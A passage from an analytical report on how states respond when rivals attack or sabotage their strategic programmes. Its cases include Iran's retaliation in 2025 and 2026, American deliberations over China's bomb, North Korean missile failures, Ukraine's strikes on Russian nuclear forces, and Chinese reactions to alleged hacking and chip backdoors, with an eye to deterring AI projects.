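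Diplomats have so far made little lasting use of any time gained. The nine-month delay that Israeli media reported in 2021 passed without a restored deal. The next war began eight months after the June 2025 war ended, and American and Iranian negotiators were still holding indirect talks in Geneva in the weeks before it. The June 2026 memorandum is the best evidence that military pressure can bring concessions on enriched uranium, but Iran also gave up most of its enriched uranium under the 2015 deal without having been bombed.

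The attacks have strengthened the public case in Iran for building a bomb. In October 2026 a parliamentary spokesman, Ebrahim Rezaei, said MPs had at least ten early-stage proposals for leaving the NPT, and he called for enrichment to 90% (Lebanon24's *إيران تدرس الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي*). The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, has called leaving the treaty a "necessity", according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*. But hardliners have an incentive to make such threats during negotiations, and Iran has not taken a final decision. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, summarising Al Jazeera, reports that the official policy against nuclear weapons has not changed. Pezeshkian bases that policy on a religious decree by Khamenei, whom American and Israeli strikes killed on the first day of the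 2026 war.

An attack can delay a bomb and still make one more likely. Suppose that at the end of each year a government has a 10% chance of deciding to build a bomb, which would then take one year. An attack lengthens the work to three years but angers the government enough to raise the yearly chance to 15%. The attack lowers the chance that the state has a bomb after five years from 34% to 28%, but raises the chance after ten years from 61% to 68%, because the higher yearly chance eventually outweighs the two-year delay.

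The attacker could try to renew the delay by attacking again, but it would need to know where the equipment is, and inspectors can no longer say even where Iran keeps its uranium. Secrecy might therefore protect what remains of the programme. It could also provoke another attack, because a rival that cannot check what is in the tunnels may assume the worst.

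## How did Iran retaliate once its programme was attacked openly in 2025 and 2026?

Iran fired missiles at American forces within two days of each open American attack, but its second response was much broader. In June 2025 it warned the United States before striking an air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed the next day. After the American and Israeli attacks of 28 February 2026, it hit bases, airports and oil facilities across the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. At the beginning of December 2026, Iran and the United States had still not reached a settlement.

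Iran's retaliation was larger in 2026 partly because its leaders were defending their lives and their rule as well as what remained of their enrichment plants. The attacks that February killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Donald Trump urged Iranians to take control of their government.

### A strike with advance notice

On 13 June 2025, Israel began a war with Iran by attacking its nuclear facilities, missile factories, senior officers and nuclear scientists, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026). Iran called the attack an act of war and replied with waves of drones and dozens of ballistic missiles. By 23 June, at least 24 people had died in Israel and, by one human rights group's count, at least 974 in Iran.

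The United States joined on 22 June, striking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with bombers and a submarine. No deaths were reported. On the evening of 23 June, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the region.

Iran warned Qatar and the United States several hours before its missile strike on the Al Udeid Air Base. Qatar closed its airspace, and satellite images taken just before the attack showed few aircraft left at the base. Trump (2025), in *Statement on Iran's Missile Strike on the Al Udeid Air Base*, thanked Iran for the "early notice", which he said had prevented any deaths or injuries. He called the strike "very weak" and said the Iranians had "gotten it all out of their 'system'".

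Iran also sent public signals, saying that the volley matched the number of bombs the United States had dropped and that it had chosen the base because it was outside populated areas, according to MPR News' *Trump claims ceasefire between Iran and Israel after Iran’s missile attack* (2025). The United States had dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs. Trump counted 14 missiles, but a Qatari general counted 19.

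Iranian state television called the attack on Al Udeid "a mighty and successful response". Iran could therefore show its own people that it had hit back while signalling to Washington that it wanted to stop. The governments Carson describes limit the danger of a wider war by hiding their attacks, but Iran retaliated openly and relied on a private warning to limit that danger.

Warning of an attack doesn't remove the risk of an accident. One missile damaged a dome housing secure communications equipment, although Trump had said the only one to get through was heading somewhere harmless. If the missile had killed Americans, Trump would have found it much harder to treat the matter as closed.

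About five hours after the attack, Trump announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel. Iran's restraint probably made this easier, but the fighting also stopped for other reasons. An Israeli official had already told reporters that Israel aimed to wind down the war within days, and Trump believed that the American raid had obliterated the nuclear sites.

Iran fired repeatedly at Israeli cities, but it struck the United States only once, at a military base, and gave notice beforehand. Both countries had bombed the nuclear programme, so the bombing cannot explain the difference. But Israel had killed senior Iranian officers and was still attacking, while the United States had carried out one raid with no reported deaths. The United States could also do far more damage if Iran provoked it. Iran seems to have based its replies more on the deaths it had suffered and the attacks it expected next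 than on the loss of its centrifuges.

### Why Iran's allies stayed out in 2025

Iran backed Hezbollah on Israel's northern border, militias close to American bases in Iraq, and the Houthis, who control much of Yemen and could attack ships in the Red Sea. The Associated Press' *Why some key Tehran allies have stayed out of the Israel-Iran conflict* reported that Hezbollah stayed out of the war even after the American raid and that the Iraqi militias remained mostly quiet. Drones damaged radar systems at two Iraqi bases shortly after the Al Udeid strike, but this was minor compared with the more than 170 attacks that Iran-backed groups had made on American and allied forces in Iraq and Syria after October 2023.

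Weakness is one explanation for why Iran's allied armed groups stayed out of the 2025 war. The Associated Press points to domestic political concerns and heavy losses in nearly two years of regional conflict. Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in 2024, and RUSI's *Why Did Iraq’s Militias Sit Out the Iran–Israel War* says Iraqi militia commanders feared they would be killed too. The Iraqi government was also asking them to hold back. The Stimson Center adds that the groups were used to close guidance from Iran's Revolutionary Guards, whose command structure was now fractured and overstretched.

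Iran also seems to have chosen to fight without the militias. Clingendael's *The Silent Frontlines* (2025) calls this a conscious decision by Iranian leaders, who believed they could retaliate against Israel directly. RUSI likewise lists discouragement from Iran among the militias' reasons for staying out. The Houthis are the best evidence for this explanation because they were still strong and some of their leaders reportedly wanted to resume fighting the United States. Maysaa Shuja al-Deen, a Yemen specialist quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, thought Iran had either not asked them to join or told them to stand down, to avoid deeper American involvement.

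Researchers have seen few of the messages between Tehran and these groups, so they mostly infer Iran's wishes from what the groups did. Both explanations could be true, since a weakened Hezbollah would have welcomed an excuse to stay out, and Iran had little reason to push it into a war that might soon end.

### A much wider reply in 2026

Trump's stated aims in February 2026 were to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles, eliminate its navy, stop it from ever getting a nuclear weapon and end its support for proxies. Iran retaliated on the first day of the attacks by striking Israel and American military facilities in Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It also struck the Gulf states' own airports and oil facilities.

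*Middle East Overview* (2026) by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, counts more than 660 events and at least 41 deaths in the Gulf by 8 April. Iran attacked the UAE most heavily. By 9 April the UAE had intercepted 2,256 drones and 537 ballistic missiles, many times the number of missiles Iran had fired at Al Udeid the previous summer. In Qatar, the state energy company halted liquefied natural gas production at Ras Laffan after a drone attack on 2 March.

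Al Udeid shows the change most clearly. An Iranian ballistic missile struck the base on 4 March. An American military magazine later reported that several missiles in the early weeks of the war had disabled the base's air operations centre, from which the United States had directed its air campaigns in the Middle East for more than twenty years. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 13 American service members killed in the war.

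The most obvious reason Iran abandoned its restraint of 2025 is the threat to the government's survival. Leaders who expect their enemies to overthrow them have less to lose from a wider war, and there may be no point in signalling a wish to stop if the enemy wants to remove them anyway.

Iran's leaders may also have concluded that restraint had failed. They had given notice before striking Al Udeid in 2025, yet the United States attacked again eight months later. Trump had called that strike "very weak", which could have strengthened the case for hitting harder. A harsher reply in 2025 might not have prevented the 2026 war, though, because Trump had other reasons for going to war, including Iran's refusal to end all enrichment.

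Iran's decentralised military strategy may have contributed too. Such a strategy lets units keep fighting if their commanders die or lose contact with them. This helps a state survive an attack on its leaders but makes a carefully limited reply harder to coordinate.

These explanations are difficult to separate because the killing of Khamenei, the demand for a change of government and the much larger bombing campaign all came at the same time. A later exchange helps a little. After the United States bombed Iranian minelaying positions on Larak Island in the late summer of 2026, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces at two bases in Jordan. Sources close to US officials said the missiles did no serious damage. The reply was far smaller than the one in March, which suggests that Iran could still adjust its response to the size of an attack, though it may also have had fewer missiles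 by then.

Iran's attacks on the Gulf states were horizontal escalation, meaning that they widened the war to more countries. Iran said it could legitimately target any country whose territory its enemies used for attacks. The UN Security Council rejected that position and condemned the strikes. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain responded by attacking Iran and fighting its Iraqi allies. Saudi Arabia struck Iranian launch sites in secret, perhaps to limit escalation, as Carson would expect. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) reported that by May the UAE had become more assertive towards Iran and was deepening its security ties with Israel.

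### When the allies joined in

In 2026 the Iranian allies that had stayed out of the previous war joined at different times. Iraqi factions joined at once, according to an opinion article in Middle East Eye. *A Multi-Front Battle* (Anan, 2026) reports that Hezbollah waited two days before announcing its entry on 2 March with rockets and drones aimed at northern Israel. The Houthis had joined by early April.

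Their return weakens the argument that they stayed out in 2025 only because they were too weak. Hezbollah had eight months to recover between the wars, but it was still much weaker than before its losses in 2024. The killing of Khamenei gave it a stronger motive to fight, and Iran's government was now in danger. An ally that stays out of a limited war may still join one that threatens its patron's survival.

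On 11 March Hezbollah and the Revolutionary Guards launched their first simultaneous attack on Israel. Hezbollah fired 200 missiles, but Israel reported that only two hit its territory, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran’s Shi’ite Allies Step Up Strikes Despite Weakened Hand* (2026). Even if Israel understated the number of hits, the attack did far less damage than Israel's reply. Israeli forces moved deep into southern Lebanon, and the fighting had displaced nearly one million civilians by early April, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran Taps Its Axis of Resistance for Reinforcement* (2026). Hezbollah had wanted to restore its ability to deter Israel, but it gave Israel a reason to occupy Lebanese land.

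The Iraqi militias attacked American bases and Gulf states. The Soufan Center sees the attacks partly as support for Iran and partly as a revival of the militias' older effort to reduce American influence in Iraq. By May, the attacks had led the United States to press Iraq to keep Iran-backed figures out of influential government positions, and militia leaders were threatening to withdraw their support from the new prime minister.

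The Houthis did more to improve their own position. In September they began an offensive in Yemen, and in October they launched drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia. CBS News reported in November that Yemeni government-backed forces had pulled back from areas along the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea. Saudi Arabia exports oil through this strait, so the Houthis, an ally of Iran, could now threaten a second major oil route. But they were also fighting Yemen's civil war, and would have wanted that coast even if no one had bombed Iran.

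### Cyber attacks during the fighting

Iran's hackers were slower to respond than its missile crews. The first week of the 2026 war was quiet in cyberspace. Iran was under an internet shutdown, which may have disrupted hackers working inside the country. Iran may also have lacked access to important networks when the war began, as the Lonergans would expect.

On 11 March, the day of the joint missile attack on Israel, hackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. That is more than twice the number of computers Shamoon destroyed at Saudi Aramco in 2012. A group called Handala claimed responsibility, and the US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry is behind the group. Handala described the attack as revenge for an American strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed at least 175 people. If that was the real motive, the hack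 was not retaliation for attacks on the nuclear programme.

American officials also reported that hackers linked to Iran had broken into the control systems of water and energy facilities. These intrusions resemble earlier ones at the Bowman Dam and American water utilities, and none is known to have done physical damage comparable to Stuxnet's.

Israel counted about 1,600 cyber incidents in June 2025 and about 4,800 in the 2026 war. The 2026 war lasted longer, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the attacks became more intense. If the first count covers the 12 days of fighting and the second covers the 40 days up to the April ceasefire, the daily average fell slightly, from about 133 to 120. Such totals can also give a failed attempt to steal a password the same weight as an attack that wipes data.

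None of these attacks is known to have changed American or Israeli military plans. Hacking also did not replace force, as Jensen and Valeriano think it sometimes can, because Iran was already firing missiles and drones on a large scale. The attack on Stryker let Iran reach a company inside the United States, beyond the range of its missiles. It added to the damage but gave neither side a way to de-escalate.

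### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon rents the computers in these centres to businesses and governments for storing data and running software, including AI systems. The Revolutionary Guards justified the attacks by saying that such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work.

Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, because a cloud company may serve thousands of customers from the same building and does not publish what each does there. Amazon was also an attractive target because it is a famous American company with expensive, lightly defended property within range of Iranian drones. Iran may have chosen Saudi Aramco in 2012 for similar reasons.

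Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that the sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, about six months after the first strikes. Physical damage may not explain all of that delay, because fighting resumed in July and a company has little reason to install new computers in a building that another drone might hit.

On 21 July the Guards claimed, through the semi-official Iranian news agency Tasnim, to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), writing for the Turkish agency Anadolu, reported that Bahrain, the United States and Amazon made no immediate comment and that nobody could independently verify the claim at the time. The September outage does not confirm it, because the drones had already damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain in March. Confirmation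 would require satellite images from before and after 21 July, or a statement from Amazon.

The Guards reportedly presented the July strike as a response to an attack on Darkhovin, a nuclear site in south-western Iran. If so, it is the most direct known case of a state claiming to have hit data centres in retaliation for an attack on a nuclear site. But Altawell's report does not mention Darkhovin. It describes a wider exchange in which the United States had stepped up its attacks and Iran was striking bases in several countries, so the Guards might have attacked Amazon that week even if Darkhovin had not been attacked.

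### Which replies changed American or Israeli behaviour?

| Iranian or allied reply | What it achieved | What the United States or Israel did next |
|---|---|---|
| Al Udeid, June 2025 | Minor damage, no deaths | Trump announced a ceasefire within hours, but attacked again eight months later |
| Strikes on Gulf states and bases, 2026 | Deaths, damaged bases and lost energy production | Kept bombing until the April ceasefire |
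| Hezbollah's rockets, 2026 | Few reported hits | Israel invaded southern Lebanon |
| Closure of Hormuz, 2026 | A worldwide energy shock | The US bombed Iranian forces along the strait, blockaded Iran's ports, then agreed to a deal |
| Cyber attacks, 2026 | Nearly 80,000 wiped devices at one company | No known change in military plans |
| Attacks on data centres, 2026 | Months of lost service | No known change in military plans |

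The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had the clearest effect on American behaviour. From 19 March, American aircraft attacked Iranian ships and drones to try to reopen it. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Pakistan failed, and on 13 April the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Later in the war, reopening the strait became one of the United States' main goals, alongside a nuclear agreement.

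In the memorandum of 17 June, Iran agreed to open the strait and the United States agreed to lift its blockade. The two sides also set aside 60 days for negotiations, and the text promised Iran a $300 billion reconstruction fund paid for by its neighbours, according to the Center for Israel Education. The United States therefore agreed to stop fighting before resolving the nuclear dispute, one of its main reasons for going to war.

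This was a smaller victory for Iran than it appears. The United States had imposed the blockade after Iran closed the strait, so ending both would only have returned the two countries to where they started. The reconstruction money would have been a gain, but it depended on countries that Iran had spent weeks bombing. The attacks on Iran had also done enormous damage, which may have made its leaders as eager for a deal as Trump was.

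The agreement soon broke down, and within ten days the two sides were fighting over access to the strait again. On 8 July the United States launched new strikes in response to attacks on ships, and Iran retaliated (Dawn, *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes*, 2026). The United States paused the strikes in late July. By September it was destroying Iranian oil tankers in response to attempted missile attacks on a warship, and Iran was firing at a base in Jordan. Jordan said it had intercepted 18 missiles without casualties. The price of Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, rose above $100 a barrel.

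Israel's behaviour changed less than America's. Israel was not a party to the June memorandum, although the United States promised that Israel's war with Hezbollah would stop. Israel and Iran had already clashed directly on 7 June, for the first time since the April ceasefire, according to Annahar's *Escalation and fragile ceasefire* (2026). Iranian missiles may have contributed to Israel's decision to wind down the June 2025 war, but Israel also believed it had achieved much of what it wanted.

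The economic damage eventually affected American politics. The Republicans lost the Senate in November 2026, and Vice President JD Vance wrote the next day that "the reason we lost is the war." JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) reports that Trump called this accurate but said he would "absolutely" do it again to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. High fuel prices had hurt his party without changing his stated view of the war. They might influence the next Congress or a future president more.

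By the start of December, diplomacy had been deadlocked for months, mainly over the strait. Iran was reporting that ships had hit mines and was demanding that they follow its route, while American forces escorted tankers and maintained a renewed blockade. *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Qatar said the two sides were still exchanging messages. The newspaper had reported in late August that Trump had lost interest in the original terms of the June deal and preferred economic pressure.

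Israel National News (2026) reports that Trump has since said he is leaning towards another large military campaign after the start of 2027 unless there is an agreement. Iran's parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said the country could not remain for long in a state of "no war and no peace". JNS, citing CBS News, reports that the United States and Israel have discussed a new offensive.

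The long standoff also strains the American military. Al Bayan (2026), an Emirati newspaper citing the Financial Times, reports that US Central Command warned that keeping so many forces in the region into 2027 could reduce their readiness for threats elsewhere. An American military official disputed this account and denied that the command had said time was running out. If the warning was real, it could push Washington to compromise, or to attack before its forces become less prepared.

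## Does a victim with nuclear weapons respond differently?

Iran, Iraq, Syria and Egypt had no nuclear weapons when their rivals attacked their programmes. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have them, so any plan to deter AI projects by sabotage would have to work against states that can hit back much harder. No nuclear-armed state has responded to sabotage with a nuclear weapon, and a state without nuclear weapons could also have made most of the known responses. But few of these attacks did serious damage, and the most damaging took place during a war.

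### Why the United States left China's bomb alone

American officials spent more than a year discussing how to stop China's nuclear programme before its first test in October 1964. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes a study the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed in April 1963. Its options for making China accept a ban on nuclear tests ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on weapons plants. The chiefs thought joint action with the Soviet Union had the best chance, but could not guarantee that even open force would succeed.

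The Soviet Union did not want to help. In May 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, tried to start a private discussion of China with the Soviet ambassador, who refused, partly because Moscow objected to an American plan for sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies. According to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), American officials considered arranging with Moscow an "accidental" bombing of Chinese nuclear facilities. But when an American envoy raised China's programme that July, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not admit that it worried him.

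The fullest explanation of why the United States did not attack China's nuclear plants is by Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, Johnson (1964) estimated that an attack would stop the plants for four or five years at best, and that the United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. It also could not be sure of finding every site. Johnson listed a reactor at Baotou that he believed was making plutonium and an enrichment plant at Lanzhou that he believed was unfinished. When China tested its first bomb, American scientists were surprised to find that it contained enriched uranium instead of plutonium.

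Johnson objected mainly that the benefit of an attack did not justify the political damage. He expected China to remain cautious because the United States could destroy it in a nuclear war, whatever China built. An unprovoked attack would make the United States look like the aggressor and would contradict its public message that a Chinese bomb mattered little. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, responded favourably to a related study, which concluded that "present policies require no change".

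Johnson also predicted how China would respond. If Taiwan sent saboteurs with American help, China might hide the damage, or make superficial repairs so that aerial photographs could not show whether a reactor still worked. Or it might attack Taiwan, leaving Washington to choose between a wider fight and abandoning an ally. If the United States openly bombed the plants after China had built a few weapons, Johnson thought a nuclear reply "exceedingly unlikely", because China would want to keep those weapons to deter a larger attack. China might instead do similar damage with conventional weapons, such as by bombing an Indian reactor during a war with India, and rely on its nuclear weapons to discourage a severe response.

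One view is that a nuclear-armed victim can retaliate more boldly with conventional weapons because its rival is afraid to escalate. This is a narrower version of what political scientists call the stability-instability paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons make a major war less likely but can make smaller attacks seem safer.

Some officials disagreed with Johnson. Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. But on 15 September 1964 he and President Lyndon Johnson's other senior advisers opposed an unprovoked unilateral US attack, though they were open to joint action with Moscow. Bundy later described the whole discussion as "talk, not serious planning or real intent" (Burr and Richelson, 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*).

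That December, two months after the test, George Rathjens of the US arms control agency argued that Robert Johnson had underestimated the benefits of an attack. Rathjens believed destroying China's plants could discourage other countries from seeking a bomb. A presidential committee on nuclear proliferation considered recommending an attack but left it out of its final report, as Burr recounts in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*.

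China had no nuclear weapons during most of these discussions, so fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot explain American restraint. Washington held back mainly because it expected an attack to cause a short delay and serious political damage. The risk to Taiwan and possible Soviet involvement also mattered, but Johnson gave them less weight.

### The Soviet threats of 1969

By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal. The CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a surprise attack could have destroyed. In November 1968 Mao Zedong told a visitor that China was "in a sense" still a non-nuclear power.

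In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Moscow then offered border talks while hinting that it might attack China's nuclear sites (Gerson 2010, *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*). In June, Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised such attacks. On 18 August a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Burr (2001), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, notes that the officer may have been trying to intimidate China, testing American reactions to a real plan, or both.

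China largely ignored the early threats. It began preparing urgently for war after 27 August, when the CIA director told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments about a possible strike. The government ordered people in major cities to dig shelters and made plans to evacuate them. On 11 September Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport. Zhou said China did not want war but would fight "to the bitter end" if the Soviet Union destroyed its nuclear bases.

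The meeting with Kosygin did not reassure China's leaders for long, because they noticed that he had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. In mid-October they left Beijing, fearing that Moscow would use the coming border talks as cover for a surprise attack. On 18 October, although nobody had attacked a Chinese nuclear site, China put its nuclear forces on full alert, which Gerson says it had never done before and had not done again by 2010. Moscow had wanted to frighten China into negotiating, but it probably had not intended the added risk of accidental nuclear war that the alert created.

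Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike on China, though it may have given more thought to a conventional one. Most Soviet military specialists did not fear nuclear retaliation, because they expected a first strike to destroy China's few weapons. They worried more about China's enormous army, which could have invaded Soviet territory or drawn Soviet forces into a guerrilla war. American analysts added that China could rebuild its plants and that Moscow could not be certain of destroying every weapon.

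This account of Soviet thinking depends heavily on the memoir of a Soviet defector, Arkady Shevchenko, and on American intelligence estimates. Soviet archives could show that the Chinese bomb mattered more than it suggests. Moscow also had less reason to attack once China had agreed to negotiate, so it may have held back because its threats had worked.

The 1969 case is a poor guide to how a rival would treat China now. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, some of them on submarines and mobile missiles that an attacker would struggle to find. A rival could no longer expect to escape nuclear retaliation by striking first. The case is more useful as evidence that a nuclear-armed state may put its weapons on alert merely because it expects an attack.

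### North Korea's failing missiles

North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, may be the closest known case of a nuclear-armed state facing long-term sabotage of a strategic programme. In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to intensify cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean missile tests. The American government has not published an account of the operation or its results.

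The main evidence that the operation worked was that the Musudan, a medium-range missile, failed in about seven of its eight tests in 2016. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the missile might have failed that often without sabotage. If a new missile of this kind normally failed half the time, the probability of at least seven failures in eight tests would be only 3.5%, but if it normally failed three-quarters of the time, the probability would be 37%. A high normal failure rate is plausible because North Korea had modified the Musudan from an old Soviet design. Sanger and Broad acknowledged that bad parts and poor engineering could explain many of the failures.

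In 2016 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, reportedly ordered an investigation into possible American sabotage. His engineers soon stopped testing the Musudan missile and turned to missiles with a different engine. In 2017 they successfully launched the first North Korean missiles able to reach the United States. Sabotage may have encouraged the change of design, but the Musudan's repeated failures would have been reason enough.

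None of North Korea's known attacks is clearly a reply to the interference. Its hackers attacked Sony Pictures in November 2014, but probably because of a comedy film about killing Kim. In February 2016 they stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and in May 2017 they released WannaCry, ransomware that locked computers around the world. North Korea needed money and would probably have carried out both operations anyway.

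Kim may not have known whether the United States caused the failures. If he did know, retaliating openly would have drawn attention to the failures and might have encouraged the Americans to continue. Nuclear weapons might have made North Korea bolder, but it could respond better by building a missile that worked.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian nuclear forces

Ukraine has done far more visible damage to the forces of a nuclear power. In May 2024 its drones attacked two early-warning radar stations that Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles, one near Armavir in southern Russia and the other near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir, but the effect of the attack near Orsk was less clear.

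Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed the use of nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked critical state or military sites in a way that would undermine Russia's ability to respond to a nuclear attack. An early-warning radar could plausibly be such a site. The Washington Post reported that American officials had told Ukraine they were worried about its attacks on these radars, because Russia might think its ability to deter the United States was weakening. Ukraine argued that the radars helped Russia in the war, but the American officials doubted this.

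Russia made no nuclear response to the radar attacks, and any reprisal for them is hard to identify. It held an exercise with short-range nuclear weapons in May, but it had announced it on 6 May and begun it two days before the attack at Armavir. The defence ministry said the exercise was a response to threatening remarks by Western officials.

In November 2024 President Vladimir Putin approved a new doctrine that lowered Russia's threshold for using nuclear weapons. The old doctrine allowed a nuclear response to conventional aggression that threatened the existence of the state, while the new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both. Two days after the doctrine took effect, Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the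 Oreshnik, without a nuclear warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin said this was a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against Russia, so it was probably not a delayed response to the attacks on the radars.

A more serious test came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks inside Russia at several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit and around ten destroyed. Many were long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia no longer makes some of these models.

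Three days after the attack on Russia's bombers, Putin told President Donald Trump that Russia would have to respond. On the night of 5 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine, and its defence ministry called this a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Yet Russia had already launched 472 drones on the night before the bombers were attacked. The later bombardment included many more missiles, so it may have been a real reprisal, but Russia was already carrying out attacks of this kind regularly.

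Russia may have shown restraint because the losses did not threaten its ability to fight a nuclear war. Most of its long-range warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which Ukraine had not attacked. Using a nuclear weapon would also have risked American intervention and angered China, an important trading partner, and Russia could hurt Ukraine badly without one. Russian doctrine permits the use of nuclear weapons in certain circumstances but does not require it.

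Russia's arsenal probably influenced Ukraine's supporters more than it changed Russia's responses. The United States and its allies limited which weapons they supplied and where Ukraine could use them, partly because they feared a wider war. Ukraine, which was already fighting for its survival, had less reason to be cautious. A state that sabotaged a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime would have more to lose, so the lack of a nuclear response to Ukraine's attacks is weak evidence that a similar attack would be safe for that state.

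### Fires and parcels in Europe

Russia has also used sabotage against countries that help Ukraine. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press had mapped 59 incidents by March 2025, but its list also included cyber attacks, propaganda and spying. Both counts depend on officials publicly blaming Russia, so some of the increase may reflect officials' greater willingness to investigate and accuse.

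Many of those who carried out the attacks were amateurs. European governments expelled hundreds of suspected Russian intelligence officers after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which left Russia with fewer professionals there. Russian intelligence services turned to people they could recruit online for small payments. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine, including satellite communications equipment. Their organiser, a young British man called Dylan Earl, had contacted Russia's Wagner mercenary group through the Telegram messaging service. A court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

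Other operations could have killed many people. In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at freight centres in Germany, Poland and Britain. Western officials suspected that Russian military intelligence was testing a way to attack cargo aircraft. In November 2025, an explosion damaged a Polish railway line that carries supplies to Ukraine. Poland's prime minister said the suspects were two Ukrainians working for Russia.

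The timing and the targets suggest that Russia was responding to European support for Ukraine in general. Attacks quadrupled in 2023, before Ukraine struck the radars or the bombers, and the London fire came two months before the first radar attack. Several targets stored or transported aid. Russia could hope to make helping Ukraine more expensive and less popular, but it would have had little reason to attack a British warehouse in retaliation for a particular Ukrainian drone attack.

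Annual totals cannot rule out a link between individual attacks, and even monthly totals would be hard to interpret, because Europe was also imposing new sanctions and sending new weapons. This campaign is better evidence that a nuclear power will use deniable violence while protected by its arsenal than that it will avenge a particular act of sabotage.

### China's complaints about hackers and chips

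China's responses have been much milder, but so have the alleged attacks. On 19 October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which maintains the official time and provides the accurate timekeeping that banks, power grids and communications networks need. The ministry said the agency had stolen data from employees' phones in 2022, entered the centre's computers with stolen passwords in 2023, and used 42 hacking tools against its networks.

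The ministry said the hackers had tried to prepare for an attack on a high-precision timing system, but that China had stopped them. It did not claim that they had disrupted the time signal. The American embassy did not address the specific accusation and called China the most serious cyber threat to the United States. Outsiders cannot verify the Chinese account from the evidence released. If it is accurate, the operation was spying and possibly preparation for sabotage, but it did no known physical damage.

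China responded by publicising the accusation and strengthening the centre's defences. It had gone slightly further that April, when police in Harbin named three alleged NSA employees as wanted for hacking the Asian Winter Games. Such a warrant is unlikely to lead to an arrest, but it lets China copy the American practice of charging foreign hackers by name. China may also have retaliated in secret, but its hackers were already spying on the United States on a large scale, so another intrusion would not necessarily be retaliation.

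The dispute over chips led to stronger measures, although China had not accused anyone of an attack. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips. The regulator asked whether the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, contained a "backdoor", a hidden way to track it or shut it down remotely. American lawmakers had recently proposed that exported chips be able to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches.

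Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. China may have been changing suppliers to protect itself from possible sabotage, but it also had other reasons. It had wanted to replace foreign chips for at least a decade, and American export controls had already shown that supplies could stop. The accusation was probably a mixture of sincere security concern, a bargaining tactic in a trade dispute and a convenient reason to help Chinese manufacturers.

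Publicity and regulation suited the situation because they cost China relatively little and caused no deaths. Switching suppliers also reduces the danger of later interference, which a counter-attack would not. But Chinese developers may then have to use slower chips, which could delay the programme the switch is meant to protect.

### Was the victim deterred, or did it have little to avenge?

A victim may hold back because it fears what its attacker would do next, or because the damage was too small to justify a reply. An attacker that confuses these two reasons could make a dangerous mistake.

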